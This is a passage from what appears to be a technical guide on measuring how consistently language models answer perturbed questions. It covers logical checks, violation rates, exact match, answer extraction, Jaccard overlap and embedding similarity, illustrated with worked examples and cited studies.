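Part of the loss comes from how the researchers selected the problems. Before the human review, they gave each candidate to three other models (Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini). If all three got it right, or all three got it wrong, the candidate also had to meet a condition on its similarity to the original. Most grade-school problems are easy for these models, so this filter mainly removed easy ones.

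The filter's strictness greatly affects the loss in accuracy. At the medium setting used for the table, models lost on average about 3% of their original accuracy on GSM8K with new stories, 8% on the GSM-Symbolic version and 13% on the GSM-Plus version. At the strictest setting, the average loss was about 28%. Testers should therefore use the unfiltered problems to measure how often a new story makes a model fail. The filtered ones are better suited to comparing strong models, which would otherwise get nearly everything right.

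### Why the size of a change is hard to score

A tester who changes a few facts by hand can decide each time whether the answer should change. When software generates thousands of changes, a person or a program still has to decide this for each one.

A small change in meaning can change the correct answer, while a much larger one can leave it the same. Changing "three" to "five" in the toll question hardly alters the meaning, but it raises the toll from $7 to $9. If the question also mentions that the bridge is made of steel, changing "steel" to "chocolate" greatly alters the meaning but leaves the toll at $7.

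Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, instead defined the strength of a perturbation by its effect on the reasoning that leads to the answer. Their scale, for multiple-choice questions, has four levels:

- **0:** The meaning is the same, or the change does not affect the reasoning.
- **1:** The change might affect the reasoning slightly, but the original answer still has its support.
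- **2:** The change weakens or removes the support for the original answer without clearly favoring another listed option.
- **3:** The change clearly shifts support to another listed option.

Only the two ends of the scale make it clear whether the answer should change. It should stay the same at level 0 and change at level 3.

One person rated 96 altered questions on this scale, and a second person who rated some of them largely agreed. The researchers then tried three automatic measures. One was the cosine distance between the embeddings of the original and altered questions. Another was the change in surprisal, meaning how improbable each text is according to a small language model. For the third, they gave the scale and some examples to a model judge, Gemini 3 Flash. A correlation of 1 with the human ratings would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no relationship:

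| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Cosine distance | −0.10 |
| Change in surprisal | 0.07 |
| Model judge | 0.89 |

The first two measures compare the texts without information about what would support each answer. The judge saw the question and the original reasoning.

Le and colleagues then measured how often four small models changed their answers at each level, which they call the flip rate. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama-3-8B changed its answer after 84% of the level 3 changes, which should alter the answer, and after about 16% of the level 0 changes, which should not. Across the four question sets, the flip rate at level 0 was often above 20%.

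A tester who ignores the strength of a change can get a misleading score. Suppose a test contains 60 level 0 changes and 40 level 3 changes, and Llama-3-8B responds to them at the rates above. It changes its answer about 43 times, 10 at level 0 and 33 or 34 at level 3. The model scores 43% if the tester expects a new answer every time, but 84% if the tester correctly expects one only at level 3.

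This has happened. Tutek and colleagues altered single steps in models' written reasoning and expected the final answers to change. Le and colleagues later rated those alterations and placed more than half at level 0 or 1. For most of the models, they placed fewer than 10% at level 3.

### Checks based on logic

Testers need to know something about the subject to use factual perturbations. They need less subject knowledge for logical perturbations, because the expected relation follows from the form of the statements. Testers mostly use four checks.

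**Negation.** A statement and its negation must get opposite answers. For "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge did not open in 1932", the possible results are:

| First answer | Second answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | pass |
| false | true | pass |
| true | true | violation |
| false | false | violation |

True-or-false statements work better here than yes-or-no questions, because answering "no" to a question like "Did the bridge not open in 1932?" could mean either that it did or that it didn't.

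The tester also has to make sure that the second statement is the negation of the first. "The bridge opened before 1932" and "The bridge opened after 1932" are not negations of each other, because both are false if the bridge opened in 1932. A model's answers to that pair are inconsistent only if it calls both statements true.

If a model gives probabilities for a statement and its negation, the two should add up to 1. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) describes this as the simplest form of consistency. This test is stricter than comparing true-or-false answers. If the tester counts anything above 0.5 as "true", a model that gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 passes the comparison of answers but fails the stricter test, because the probabilities add up to 1.2.

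**Symmetry.** Some relations hold in both directions. If the bridge opened in the same year as the tunnel, the tunnel opened in the same year as the bridge, so swapping the two should not change the answer. With "opened before", swapping them should change a "yes" to a "no", because the bridge and the tunnel cannot each have opened before the other.

**Implication.** If one statement (the premise) implies another (the conclusion), a model that accepts the premise must also accept the conclusion to be consistent. For example, a model that accepts that a bridge opened before 1930 must also accept that it opened before 1940. The rule about Argentina's World Cup chances in the first section is an implication expressed in probabilities.

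**Transitivity.** Some relations carry over from one pair to the next. A tester can check this with three statements:

1. The bridge opened before the tunnel.
2. The tunnel opened before the ferry terminal.
3. The bridge opened before the ferry terminal.

Suppose a model answers "true" to "the bridge opened before the tunnel" and "the tunnel opened before the ferry terminal", but "false" to "the bridge opened before the ferry terminal". At least one answer is wrong. Of the eight possible combinations of answers, this is the only one that breaks the transitivity rule. Because the statements compare dates, "false", "false", "true" is also impossible. If the bridge did not open before the tunnel, and the tunnel did not open before the ferry terminal, the bridge cannot have opened before the ferry terminal. A tester who checks only the transitivity rule will miss this second contradiction.

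*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models for contradictory answers on similar tasks, such as comparing the positions of points on a line and working out relationships in a family tree. The smaller models were highly inconsistent, and even DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, two of the strongest reasoning models of the time, sometimes gave contradictory answers.

### Calculating the violation rate

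The violation rate is the share of tests in which a model's answers break the rule. For implication and transitivity, it matters which tests count. If a model rejects the premise, no answer to the conclusion can break the rule, so it passes the test emptily. It is therefore useful to calculate two rates:

$$V = \frac{v}{N}, \qquad V_c = \frac{v}{N_c}$$

Here $v$ is the number of violations, $N$ is the number of tests, and $N_c$ is the number of tests in which the model accepted every premise. $V$ is the overall violation rate, and $V_c$ is the conditional rate. For negation and symmetry, the first answer always restricts the second, so the two rates are equal.

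The two rates can rank models differently. Suppose three models each take 100 implication tests:

| Model | Premises accepted | Violations | Overall rate | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 8 | 8% | 10% |
| B | 10 | 5 | 5% | 50% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined |

C has the best overall rate and A the worst. B broke the rule in half the cases where it accepted the premise. C rejected every premise, so its perfect score doesn't show whether it follows implications. A tester can avoid this problem by using premises that the model is likely to accept, and should report how many it did accept.

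A model that answers at random would have a conditional rate of 50% on both implication and transitivity. Its overall rate would be 25% on implication and 12.5% on transitivity, because it would accept both transitivity premises only a quarter of the time. Subtracting the overall transitivity rate from 100% would give this model a consistency score of 87.5%.

A model that says "true" to everything is harder to catch. Its answers are always identical, so it gets a perfect score on a similarity indicator. It also passes every implication and transitivity test, and these passes aren't vacuous, because it accepts every premise and every conclusion. But it fails every negation test. Real models sometimes behave this way. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of Llama-2 70B, which answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when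 asked whether it is not an organism.

A model that answers "false" to every statement passes implication and transitivity tests only because it never labels the premises true. It fails every negation test, so testers who use implication or transitivity tests should include negation tests too.

### Early results with "and" and "or"

Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, extended these checks to statements that combine several facts. They took facts from knowledge graphs, which are databases of relationships such as which city is in which country. They gave the model relevant facts from these graphs and asked it to judge both single statements and statements built with "not", "and" and "or".

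The expected answer to a combined statement follows from the model's own answers to its parts. Suppose a model accepts "The bridge opened in 1932" and rejects "The tunnel opened in 1931". It should then reject the statement that joins them with "and", and accept the one that joins them with "or". Reversing the order of the two parts should not change either answer.

The tested models, including some Llama-2 models, did not reliably follow these rules. Llama-2 sometimes accepted both a fact and its opposite, and consistency was particularly poor on complex statements. Further training on such statements, with facts from the graph supplied, made the models more consistent.

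A model can score poorly on complex statements without being bad at logic. Suppose that each of a model's answers has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. It passes a negation test if both answers are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). An "and" test involves three answers, and if both facts are true, the model passes about 75% of the time ($0.81 \times 0.9 + 0.19 \times 0.1$). The score is seven points lower even though each answer is just as likely to be right.

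### Newer results for negation

The models that Ghosh and colleagues tested are now old, but newer ones still have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. They added "not" or a similar expression to questions that ask for a name or a thing, so that "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?" The questions came from six existing test sets covering facts, logical reasoning and images.

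A negated question of this kind has many right answers, so the expected relation is looser than for a true-or-false statement. Any city except Madrid is correct, but a changed answer can still be wrong, as "banana" would be. The researchers therefore used two scoring rules. They first checked whether the answer had changed, and then whether the new answer was the right kind of thing. They included only questions the model had answered correctly without the negation.

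| Model | Changed its answer | Repeated its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.6% | 37.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% | 39.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% | 71.1% |

When the models changed their answers, they gave the right kind of answer at least 87% of the time. The main problem was that they often repeated the original answer. A tester who used exact match and expected the same answer would have counted each repeat as a success and ranked Llama 3.1 8B as the most consistent of the four models.

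Some of the repeats may occur because people rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so the model treats "not" as a mistake and answers the question without it. Yoon and colleagues checked that the negated questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but such questions can still sound unnatural. True-or-false statements avoid this problem, because "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" is an ordinary sentence, even though it is false.

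In four of the open models, the researchers also found that negation weakened the internal components that retrieve the original answer and strengthened others that promote a favored alternative, such as Paris for questions about capitals. This explains why the open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, since the weakening was not enough to overcome strong support. It also explains why they repeated the original answer more often when it was itself the favored alternative. A negation test of mostly well-known facts may therefore produce more violations than one of obscure facts.

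## Comparing answers by exact match and word overlap

For perturbations that should leave the answer unchanged, the two simplest indicators are exact match and the Jaccard index, which use only the text of the answers.

### Exact match on raw and tidied text

The strictest form of exact match compares two answers character by character. The answers to "When did the bridge open?" were:

- A: "It opened in 1932."
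- B: "The bridge opened in 1932."
- C: "It opened in 1923."
- D: "1932"

No two of these are identical, so the score is 0.

Testers therefore usually tidy, or "normalize", the answers first. For questions about stories, *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) changed everything to lower case, removed punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapsed extra spaces. These steps make "The Tower Bridge." and "tower bridge" identical. The bridge answers still differ, because they become "it opened in 1932", "bridge opened in 1932", "it opened in 1923" and "1932".

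Tidying answers before comparing them still leaves "50 years" and "Fifty years" different. It can also make different answers identical, because removing punctuation turns "1.5 km" into "15 km". The tidying steps have to suit the kind of answer the tester expects.

### Extracting the answer

Extraction keeps only the part of a reply that answers the question. A rule that takes the four-digit number from each bridge answer returns 1932, 1932, 1923 and 1932. Three of the six pairs now match, so the score is 0.5, the same score a reader would give.

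Using a rule to extract the answer from a reply works when the tester knows what form the answer will take, such as a year or the letter of an option. Even then, the rule can pick out the wrong thing. The reply "It opened in 1932, nine years after work began in 1923" contains two years, and a rule that takes the last one returns 1923.

Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found such errors in a test that puts the same 250 math problems to models in 11 languages. A widely used program for this test deletes commas, takes the last number after the word for "answer", and drops zeros after a decimal point. That suits English. Applied to numbers as a French reply might write them, it gives:

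| Number in the reply | Meaning | Extracted number |
|---|---|---|
| 2.000 | two thousand | 2 |
| 2 000 | two thousand | 000 |
| 2,00 | two | 200 |

GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Allowing for French number formats raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting faulty questions added another 8.4. In Bengali, Gemma 3 27B often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals, which the program did not convert. Its score rose from 45.2% to 91.2% after the researchers fixed the extraction and the questions.

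An error that affects every answer in the same way often does no harm to a consistency score. If the program reads 2,000 as 2 every time, the answers still match. The error does harm when it affects one version of a question and not another. For example, a program that reads the French "2.000" as 2 but the English "2,000" correctly would report that the model had changed its answer when it had not. It could also report a false match, because it would read a French "2.000" and an English "2" as the same number.

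Programs that score multiple-choice tests can also misread answers. *ABCD* (2026) describes the standard program for MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options labeled A to J. The program first looks for the phrase "answer is" followed by a letter. If this and other rules fail, it takes the last capital letter from A to J that stands alone. From the reply "It must be the second one, I think", it would extract option I, although the second option is B.

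### Replies that a program cannot read

Sometimes a rule finds no answer, and the tester has to decide what to do with the reply. *ABCD* chose an option at random. The program that Peter and colleagues started from returns an empty text when the word for "answer" is missing. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes unreadable replies from its accuracy figures.

These choices can change a consistency score considerably. Suppose a tester asks 100 ten-option questions, each in two wordings. The program can read both replies for 80 questions, and 72 of those pairs match. It can read neither reply for the other 20.

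| Treatment of unreadable replies | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| Exclude the pair | 72/80 = 90% |
| Treat both as empty texts, which match | 92/100 = 92% |
| Pick an option at random for each | about 74/100 = 74% |
| Count the pair as a mismatch | 72/100 = 72% |

Excluding unreadable replies can remove real inconsistency. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* reports a manual check of 500 replies. The program extracted an answer from 98.7% of replies, and 0.9% were false positives. Nearly half of the failures were replies that gave several contradictory answers, which a consistency test should catch.

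### Forcing a format

Testers try to make extraction easier by telling the model how to present its answer. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end each reply with "Final answer:" and the answer. A program scored the replies by fixed rules, and the researchers compared its scores with the verdicts of a model judge, which had agreed with people on 97.5% of a sample. They could then tell whether accuracy was lost because the program could not extract an answer or because it failed to match an extracted answer to the answer key.

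Failed extraction and failed matching each lowered some models' scores substantially. On math problems, Llama 3 70B broke the format more than 60% of the time. Fixed rules lowered its accuracy by 30.4 points, 29.0 of them because of failed extraction. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen 3 32B followed the format but lost 23.8 points, nearly all because of failed matching, and fell about 18 places in the ranking. Matching could fail, for instance, if a model wrote "B, Paris" where the key had only "B".

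Failed extraction is a bigger problem for a score based on pairs, because the program has to extract an answer from both replies. If extraction fails independently on 20% of replies, the program can compare only 64% of pairs ($0.8^2$). At a failure rate of 60%, it can compare only 16%.

The strictest way to force a format is to limit the model to one token, which is a word or part of a word. This removes most of the extraction problem, but it also changes the task, because the model cannot work through a problem in writing. If its reply starts with "The", the reply ends there, without an answer.

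In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added a single word, which should not change the answer, to the end of each of 900 questions from three benchmarks. The word was polite, random, or an insult of one of three strengths. They tested seven models with each kind of word, making 35 comparisons with the unaltered questions. Accuracy changed significantly in 24 of the 35 when the models gave one-token answers. When the models could answer freely, it changed significantly in only four, and about two would be expected by chance.

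These are the results for five of the models when the added word was random, such as "banana":

| Model | One token: original, then altered | Free text: original, then altered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1%, 45.9% | 79.4%, 77.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 64.7%, 60.3% | 76.2%, 74.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.7%, 25.1% | 39.1%, 38.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 26.0%, 19.5% | 30.8%, 30.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.9%, 30.4% | 38.2%, 34.3% |

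A random word lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy by about a tenth in both formats, but for the other four models, most of the effect disappeared in free text. A tester who relies on one-token replies would therefore misjudge how a chatbot behaves in conversation. Even in free text, changes to individual answers may have canceled out in the accuracy score.

### How much inconsistency comes from the scoring

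Hua and colleagues asked whether the sensitivity to wording reported in earlier studies came from those studies' scoring methods. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. The templates changed the instructions and layout around a question but not the question itself. For example, some labeled the options with numbers instead of letters or asked for the reply in a set sentence.

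One study scored the replies first with conventional rules and then with a model judge that compared each reply with the correct answer. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method ignores the written reply and takes the option the model gives the highest probability. With this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90%, depending on the prompt template. The standard deviation was 28 points with the conventional method and 0.5 points with the judge.

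The choice of method also affected how models ranked against each other. In this table, 1 means that every template ranked the models in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings were unrelated:

| Benchmark | Conventional rules | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

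The first three rows compare only four models, so a single swap in the order changes the figure a lot. The last row is the most relevant to exact match. The rules for MATH extract the final answer, simplify it and test whether two expressions are mathematically equal. They gave rankings as stable as the judge's, so a fixed rule can work well if it suits the type of answer.

Hua and colleagues concluded that sensitivity to wording is largely an artifact of scoring. Their evidence supports this for average accuracy and rankings, but less so for individual answers. They had people judge one model's replies to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. For 27% of the 300 questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. The figure was 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Scoring rules can't explain these changes, because people judged the replies. Lunardi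 and colleagues found changes on a similar scale when they reworded the questions rather than the templates.

A judge's verdicts can also depend on how the tester words its instructions. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that testers should measure this effect instead of assuming that switching to a judge adds no problems.

### The Jaccard index

Exact match gives no credit for partial agreement. The Jaccard index does, by comparing two answers as sets:

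$$J(X, Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X \cup Y|}$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the sets of items in the two answers, $|X \cap Y|$ is the number of items they share, and $|X \cup Y|$ is the number of distinct items in either. The index is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common.

If the items are words, ignoring capitals and punctuation, answer A becomes the set {it, opened, in, 1932}. These are its scores against the other three answers:

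| Pair | Same answer? | Shared words | Distinct words | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | yes | opened, in, 1932 | 6 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| A and C | no | it, opened, in | 5 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| A and D | yes | 1932 | 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

The pair that disagrees gets the highest score. The index gives every word the same weight, so a shared "it" counts as much as a shared year. No cutoff can fix this, because any cutoff low enough to accept A and D also accepts A and C.

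Word-level F1, which Hua and colleagues used for NarrativeQA, is closely related to the Jaccard index $J$. When neither answer repeats a word, F1 equals $2J/(1+J)$. "50 years" and "Fifty years" share one of three distinct words, so their Jaccard index is 0.33 and their F1 is 0.50. F1 ranks such pairs in the same order as the Jaccard index, so it would also score A and C (0.75) above A and B (0.67). But a cutoff chosen for one measure doesn't carry over to the other.

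### Choosing what goes into the sets

The items don't have to be words. A tester can leave out common words such as "it", "the" and "in", so that only content words count. Another option is to use pairs of neighboring words, such as "opened in", or only the years. Here are the scores for all six pairs of bridge answers:

| Pair | Same answer? | All words | Content words | Word pairs | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
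| A and B | yes | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1 |
| A and D | yes | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| B and D | yes | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | no | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B and C | no | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0 |
| C and D | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing common words helps, although B and D still tie with A and C. Comparing word pairs gives worse results, because D has only one word and therefore no pairs. Only comparing the sets of years separates the answers correctly, and because each answer contains one year, this is the same as extracting the year and checking for an exact match.

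Comparing all the words in two answers measures how similar their phrasing is, while comparing only the content words comes closer to measuring how similar their topics are. *ConsistencyAI* applies the index to named entities, such as people, places and organizations, to show whether two answers mention the same things. None of these comparisons shows what the answers say about those things. For example, "Smith designed the bridge and Jones paid for it" and "Jones designed the bridge and Smith paid for it" contain the same names but disagree about who did what.

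The choice of unit matters most when answers differ considerably. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put 60 questions about images to LLaVA-v1.5-7B. They compared its answers when it always picked the most likely next token with its answers when it picked tokens partly at random. The average Jaccard index was 0.34 for tokens, 0.27 for content words and 0.19 for pairs of tokens. When they restricted the random choices so tightly that the answers became almost identical, all three averages were 0.96 or 0.97.

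Comparing tokens instead of words can also raise the score of answers that give different numbers. If the model's vocabulary splits 1932 into "19" and "32", and 1923 into "19" and "23", then A and C share four of six distinct tokens, and their score rises from 0.60 to 0.67.

### Lists and multiple selections

The Jaccard index is a good choice when the answer is a set, so order and phrasing don't matter. Suppose a tester asks which countries border Switzerland. One reply lists France, Germany, Italy and Austria, and another adds Liechtenstein. Exact match gives 0, but the Jaccard index gives 4/5, or 0.80, because the replies share four of the five countries named.

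*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) applies the index to systems that look up documents before they answer. It compares the documents a system finds for different wordings of a query and reports low overlap. When the researchers supplied the same documents for every wording, the answers became more consistent but still varied. The index can be lower than a reader might expect, since two sets of five documents with three in common score 3/7, or about 0.43.

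Survey questions that ask people to select all options that apply also produce sets. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) had six models each answer a survey for cybersecurity staff ten times. They used exact match for single-choice questions, and both the Jaccard index and Hamming similarity for multiple selections. Hamming similarity is the share of options that two answers either both select or both leave unselected. If two answers each select one option out of ten, and the options differ, the Jaccard index is 0 but Hamming similarity is 0.8, because neither answer selected the other eight options. The Jaccard index is usually the better measure when people select only a few options from a long list.

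Random answers also overlap, and the overlap increases with the number of options selected. Two random selections of three options out of ten have an average Jaccard index of 0.20, and two selections of five out of ten average 0.35. A score of 0.40 would therefore be well above chance with three options selected but only slightly above it with five. Giarimpampa and colleagues estimated a chance level for their survey by shuffling the responses and comparing them again.

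### Order, length, repetition and empty answers

Turning a text into a set discards its word order. "The bridge opened before the tunnel" and "The tunnel opened before the bridge" contain the same words, so their Jaccard index is 1, although they contradict each other. Using pairs of adjacent words lowers the index only to 0.67. Similarly, a model that reverses its top three choices in a ranked list still gets a perfect score if the lists are compared as sets.

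A difference in length limits the index. If one answer has more distinct words than the other, the index cannot exceed the smaller count divided by the larger. An answer of four distinct words and one of 40 can therefore score at most 0.10, even if the longer one repeats the shorter one and adds correct detail. Rewording a question in a way that prompts the model to explain its answer will lower the score.

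Long answers can also hide a contradiction. If two answers have $n$ distinct words each and differ in only one, the index is:

$$J = \frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

For A and C, $n$ is 4 and the index is 0.60. If two answers of 60 distinct words each are identical except that one has the same wrong year, the index is 59/61, or 0.97, which is close to the maximum of 1 even though the answers contradict each other just as A and C do.

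Sets also ignore repetition. If a tester asks for a team's last three results, "win, win, loss" and "win, loss, loss" both become {win, loss} and score 1. A version of the index that counts repeats gives 0.50. It adds up the smaller count of each item across the two answers, which gives 2, and divides by the sum of the larger counts, 4.

Finally, the formula is undefined when both sets are empty, because it divides zero by zero. Bendre and colleagues set the index to 1 in this case, while *Catch Me If You Can* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2025) sets it to 0. If 10% of pairs are empty and the others average 0.60, the overall score is 0.64 under the first convention and 0.54 under the second. Empty sets are rare when the items are words but common when they are names or numbers. For example, if a model answers "I do not know" twice, the answers agree, but both sets of names are empty.

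### Three indicators under five perturbations

Sahoo and colleagues reported exact match, a Jaccard index and a semantic similarity score side by side in December 2025. They tested only one model, the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, though their title refers to smaller reasoning models. The questions came from MenatQA, a dataset about facts that change over time.

The researchers altered the questions in five ways: shuffling the words, inserting distracting material, rephrasing, adding what they call semantic noise, and combining these changes. Exact match here compares the model's answers with the answer key. The Jaccard index compares the words of the model's written reasoning before and after the change. The researchers give no formula for semantic similarity.

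| Perturbation | Exact match with the key | Jaccard index of the reasoning | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | – | – |
| Shuffled words | 0.9% | 0.331 | 0.368 |
| Distracting material | 1.3% | 0.337 | 0.345 |
| Rephrasing | 1.0% | 0.337 | 0.350 |
| Semantic noise | 1.1% | 0.328 | 0.349 |
| Combination | 1.0% | 0.327 | 0.337 |

Which change had the most effect depends on the measure. Shuffling the words hurt exact match the most but produced the highest semantic similarity. Distracting material had the best exact match and one of the highest Jaccard scores. The researchers write that it caused the sharpest fall in accuracy, but their table shows a rise. All of these differences are tiny, though. For about 1,000 questions, the highest and lowest exact match scores differ by about four answers.

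The larger disagreement is between exact match, which hardly changed, and the other two indicators, which were low throughout. Sahoo and colleagues took this as a sign that stable accuracy hid fragile reasoning. But the model matched the key on only 1.1% of questions, so its exact match score could hardly fall. According to the study's summary, the model's accuracy was above 70%. If that is right, exact match missed nearly all of its correct answers, probably because of how the model phrased them.

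A Jaccard index of 0.33 does not show that the reasoning was inconsistent either. Bendre and colleagues got almost the same figure, 0.34, from answers to identical questions, though the comparison is rough because their model and task were different. Two long texts can easily make the same argument in mostly different words. To interpret the 0.33, a tester would need to know how much the reasoning of Qwen3-0.6B varies when the question stays the same.

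The study also combined its measures into a robustness score, which was 0.73 or 0.74 for every perturbation. Most of that comes from how the score is built. Exact match on answers and a similar measure for reasoning each add 0.3 if they don't fall, however low they started. A model that got everything wrong before and after the change would therefore score 0.60, even if its two sets of replies had nothing in common.

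## Comparing answers by embedding similarity

"I love cats" and "felines are my favorite" share no words, so word overlap cannot show that they agree. Embeddings can help. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, often several hundred, and texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions.

### From text to cosine

Researchers call the model that produces embeddings an encoder. A comparison takes four steps:

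1. Split each answer into tokens.
2. Encode the tokens. Each one gets a list of numbers, or vector, that also depends on the tokens around it, so "bank" gets different vectors in "river bank" and "savings bank".
3. Pool the token vectors into one vector for the whole answer, often by averaging them.
4. Calculate the cosine of the angle between the two answers' vectors.

For two vectors $u$ and $v$ with $n$ numbers each, the cosine is:

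$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + \dots + u_nv_n}{\sqrt{u_1^2 + \dots + u_n^2}\;\sqrt{v_1^2 + \dots + v_n^2}}$$

The top line multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers and each answer has two tokens. One answer's tokens have the vectors (2, 5) and (4, 3), which average to (3, 4). The other's have (5, 2) and (3, 4), which average to (4, 3). Both averages have length 5, so the cosine is:

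$$\frac{3 \times 4 + 4 \times 3}{5 \times 5} = \frac{24}{25} = 0.96$$

The angle between the two vectors is about 16 degrees. Doubling every number in one vector would not change the angle, because it changes the vector's length but not its direction. The cosine is 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. But "yes" and "no" do not get opposite vectors, since people use the two words in similar contexts.

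Encoders accept only a limited amount of text and ignore the rest, so two long answers with the same opening can get the same embedding even if their conclusions conflict. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) had this problem with an encoder called LaBSE, because many answers were longer than 500 words. As a check, the researchers also split each answer into 250-word windows, embedded each window and averaged the results.

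With more than two answers, a tester can average the cosines of all pairs. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, instead compared each answer with the average of all the embeddings, which gives higher figures. If every embedding has length 1 and $K$ answers have a mean cosine of $c$ with their average, the mean over pairs is:

$$\frac{Kc^2 - 1}{K - 1}$$

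For ten answers with $c = 0.95$, the mean pairwise similarity is 0.89, so the two kinds of score are not comparable, even if they use the same encoder.

### What encoders learn

Encoders usually learn from pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer or two reports of the same event. Training moves the embeddings of each pair together and pushes the embeddings of unrelated texts apart. Unrelated texts usually have different topics, so an encoder can do well in training by capturing the topic, even if it neglects the details.

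This is often good enough for a search engine. Someone who searches for the date a bridge opened wants pages about that bridge, whichever year they give. But in a consistency test, nearly all the answers to a question are on the same topic, so the score should depend on whether their details agree.

### Negation

A negated sentence keeps its topic and nearly all its words, so its embedding can stay close to the original's. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using the encoder SONAR and a long sentence about funding that "may be available" for a grant program. Changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original. When the researchers negated one of the sentences, the cosine was 0.98, so the contradiction scored higher than the harmless change.

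*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) found a similar problem with GTE-large-en-v1.5. A correct answer and its negation had the second-highest similarity of the pairs tested, after the correct answer and the language model's own conclusion. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a sentence about polar bears and obesity with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Most of the general-purpose encoders tested did not score the paraphrase clearly higher than the negation.

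Embeddings may still contain information about negation despite these examples. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) points out that such tests mix up meaning and word overlap, because a negation usually keeps most of the words while a faithful paraphrase replaces many of them. When the study varied meaning and word overlap separately, reversing the meaning changed the embedding more than restating it did in 29 of 36 comparisons.

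Embeddings therefore respond to negation, but also to wording. Answers to reworded questions often differ a lot in wording, and those differences can mask the effect of a single "not". *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) made the encoder MPNet more sensitive to negation, and to hedges such as "may", by training it further on contrasting sentences written by a language model.

### Changed numbers

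The bridge answers A ("It opened in 1932") and C ("It opened in 1923") differ only in a number. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 encoders could pick out texts with the right numerical details. Their average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was highest for decimals such as 0.5, at 62%, and no better than guessing for four-digit whole numbers, which include most years. The researchers think the encoders did poorly mainly because training rewards similarity between whole sentences or paragraphs.

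Encoders also tend to treat numbers as strings of characters. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) compared embedding similarity with how close numbers were in value and how similar they looked. Closeness in value was the best predictor for only five encoders, including MiniLM and bge-m3. For most of the others, shared digits or tokens predicted similarity better. This makes A and C harder to tell apart, because 1932 and 1923 contain the same four digits.

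Embedding similarity can fail to reflect whether a number meets a condition, even when the condition is stated in words. *TabEmbed* (2026) compared queries such as "Revenue greater than 500" with a range of numbers. The similarities from Qwen3-Embedding often had almost no correlation with whether a number met the condition.

### Changed names

Names can cause the opposite problem, a large drop in similarity when little else has changed. *What is in a name?* (2025) took texts from a collection about books and made 20 copies of each with different names for the people. The plots and places stayed the same. These are the average cosines between copies:

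| Encoder | Cosine after changing only people's names |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.91 |
| distiluse-base-multilingual-cased-v2 | 0.848 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.815 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.749 |

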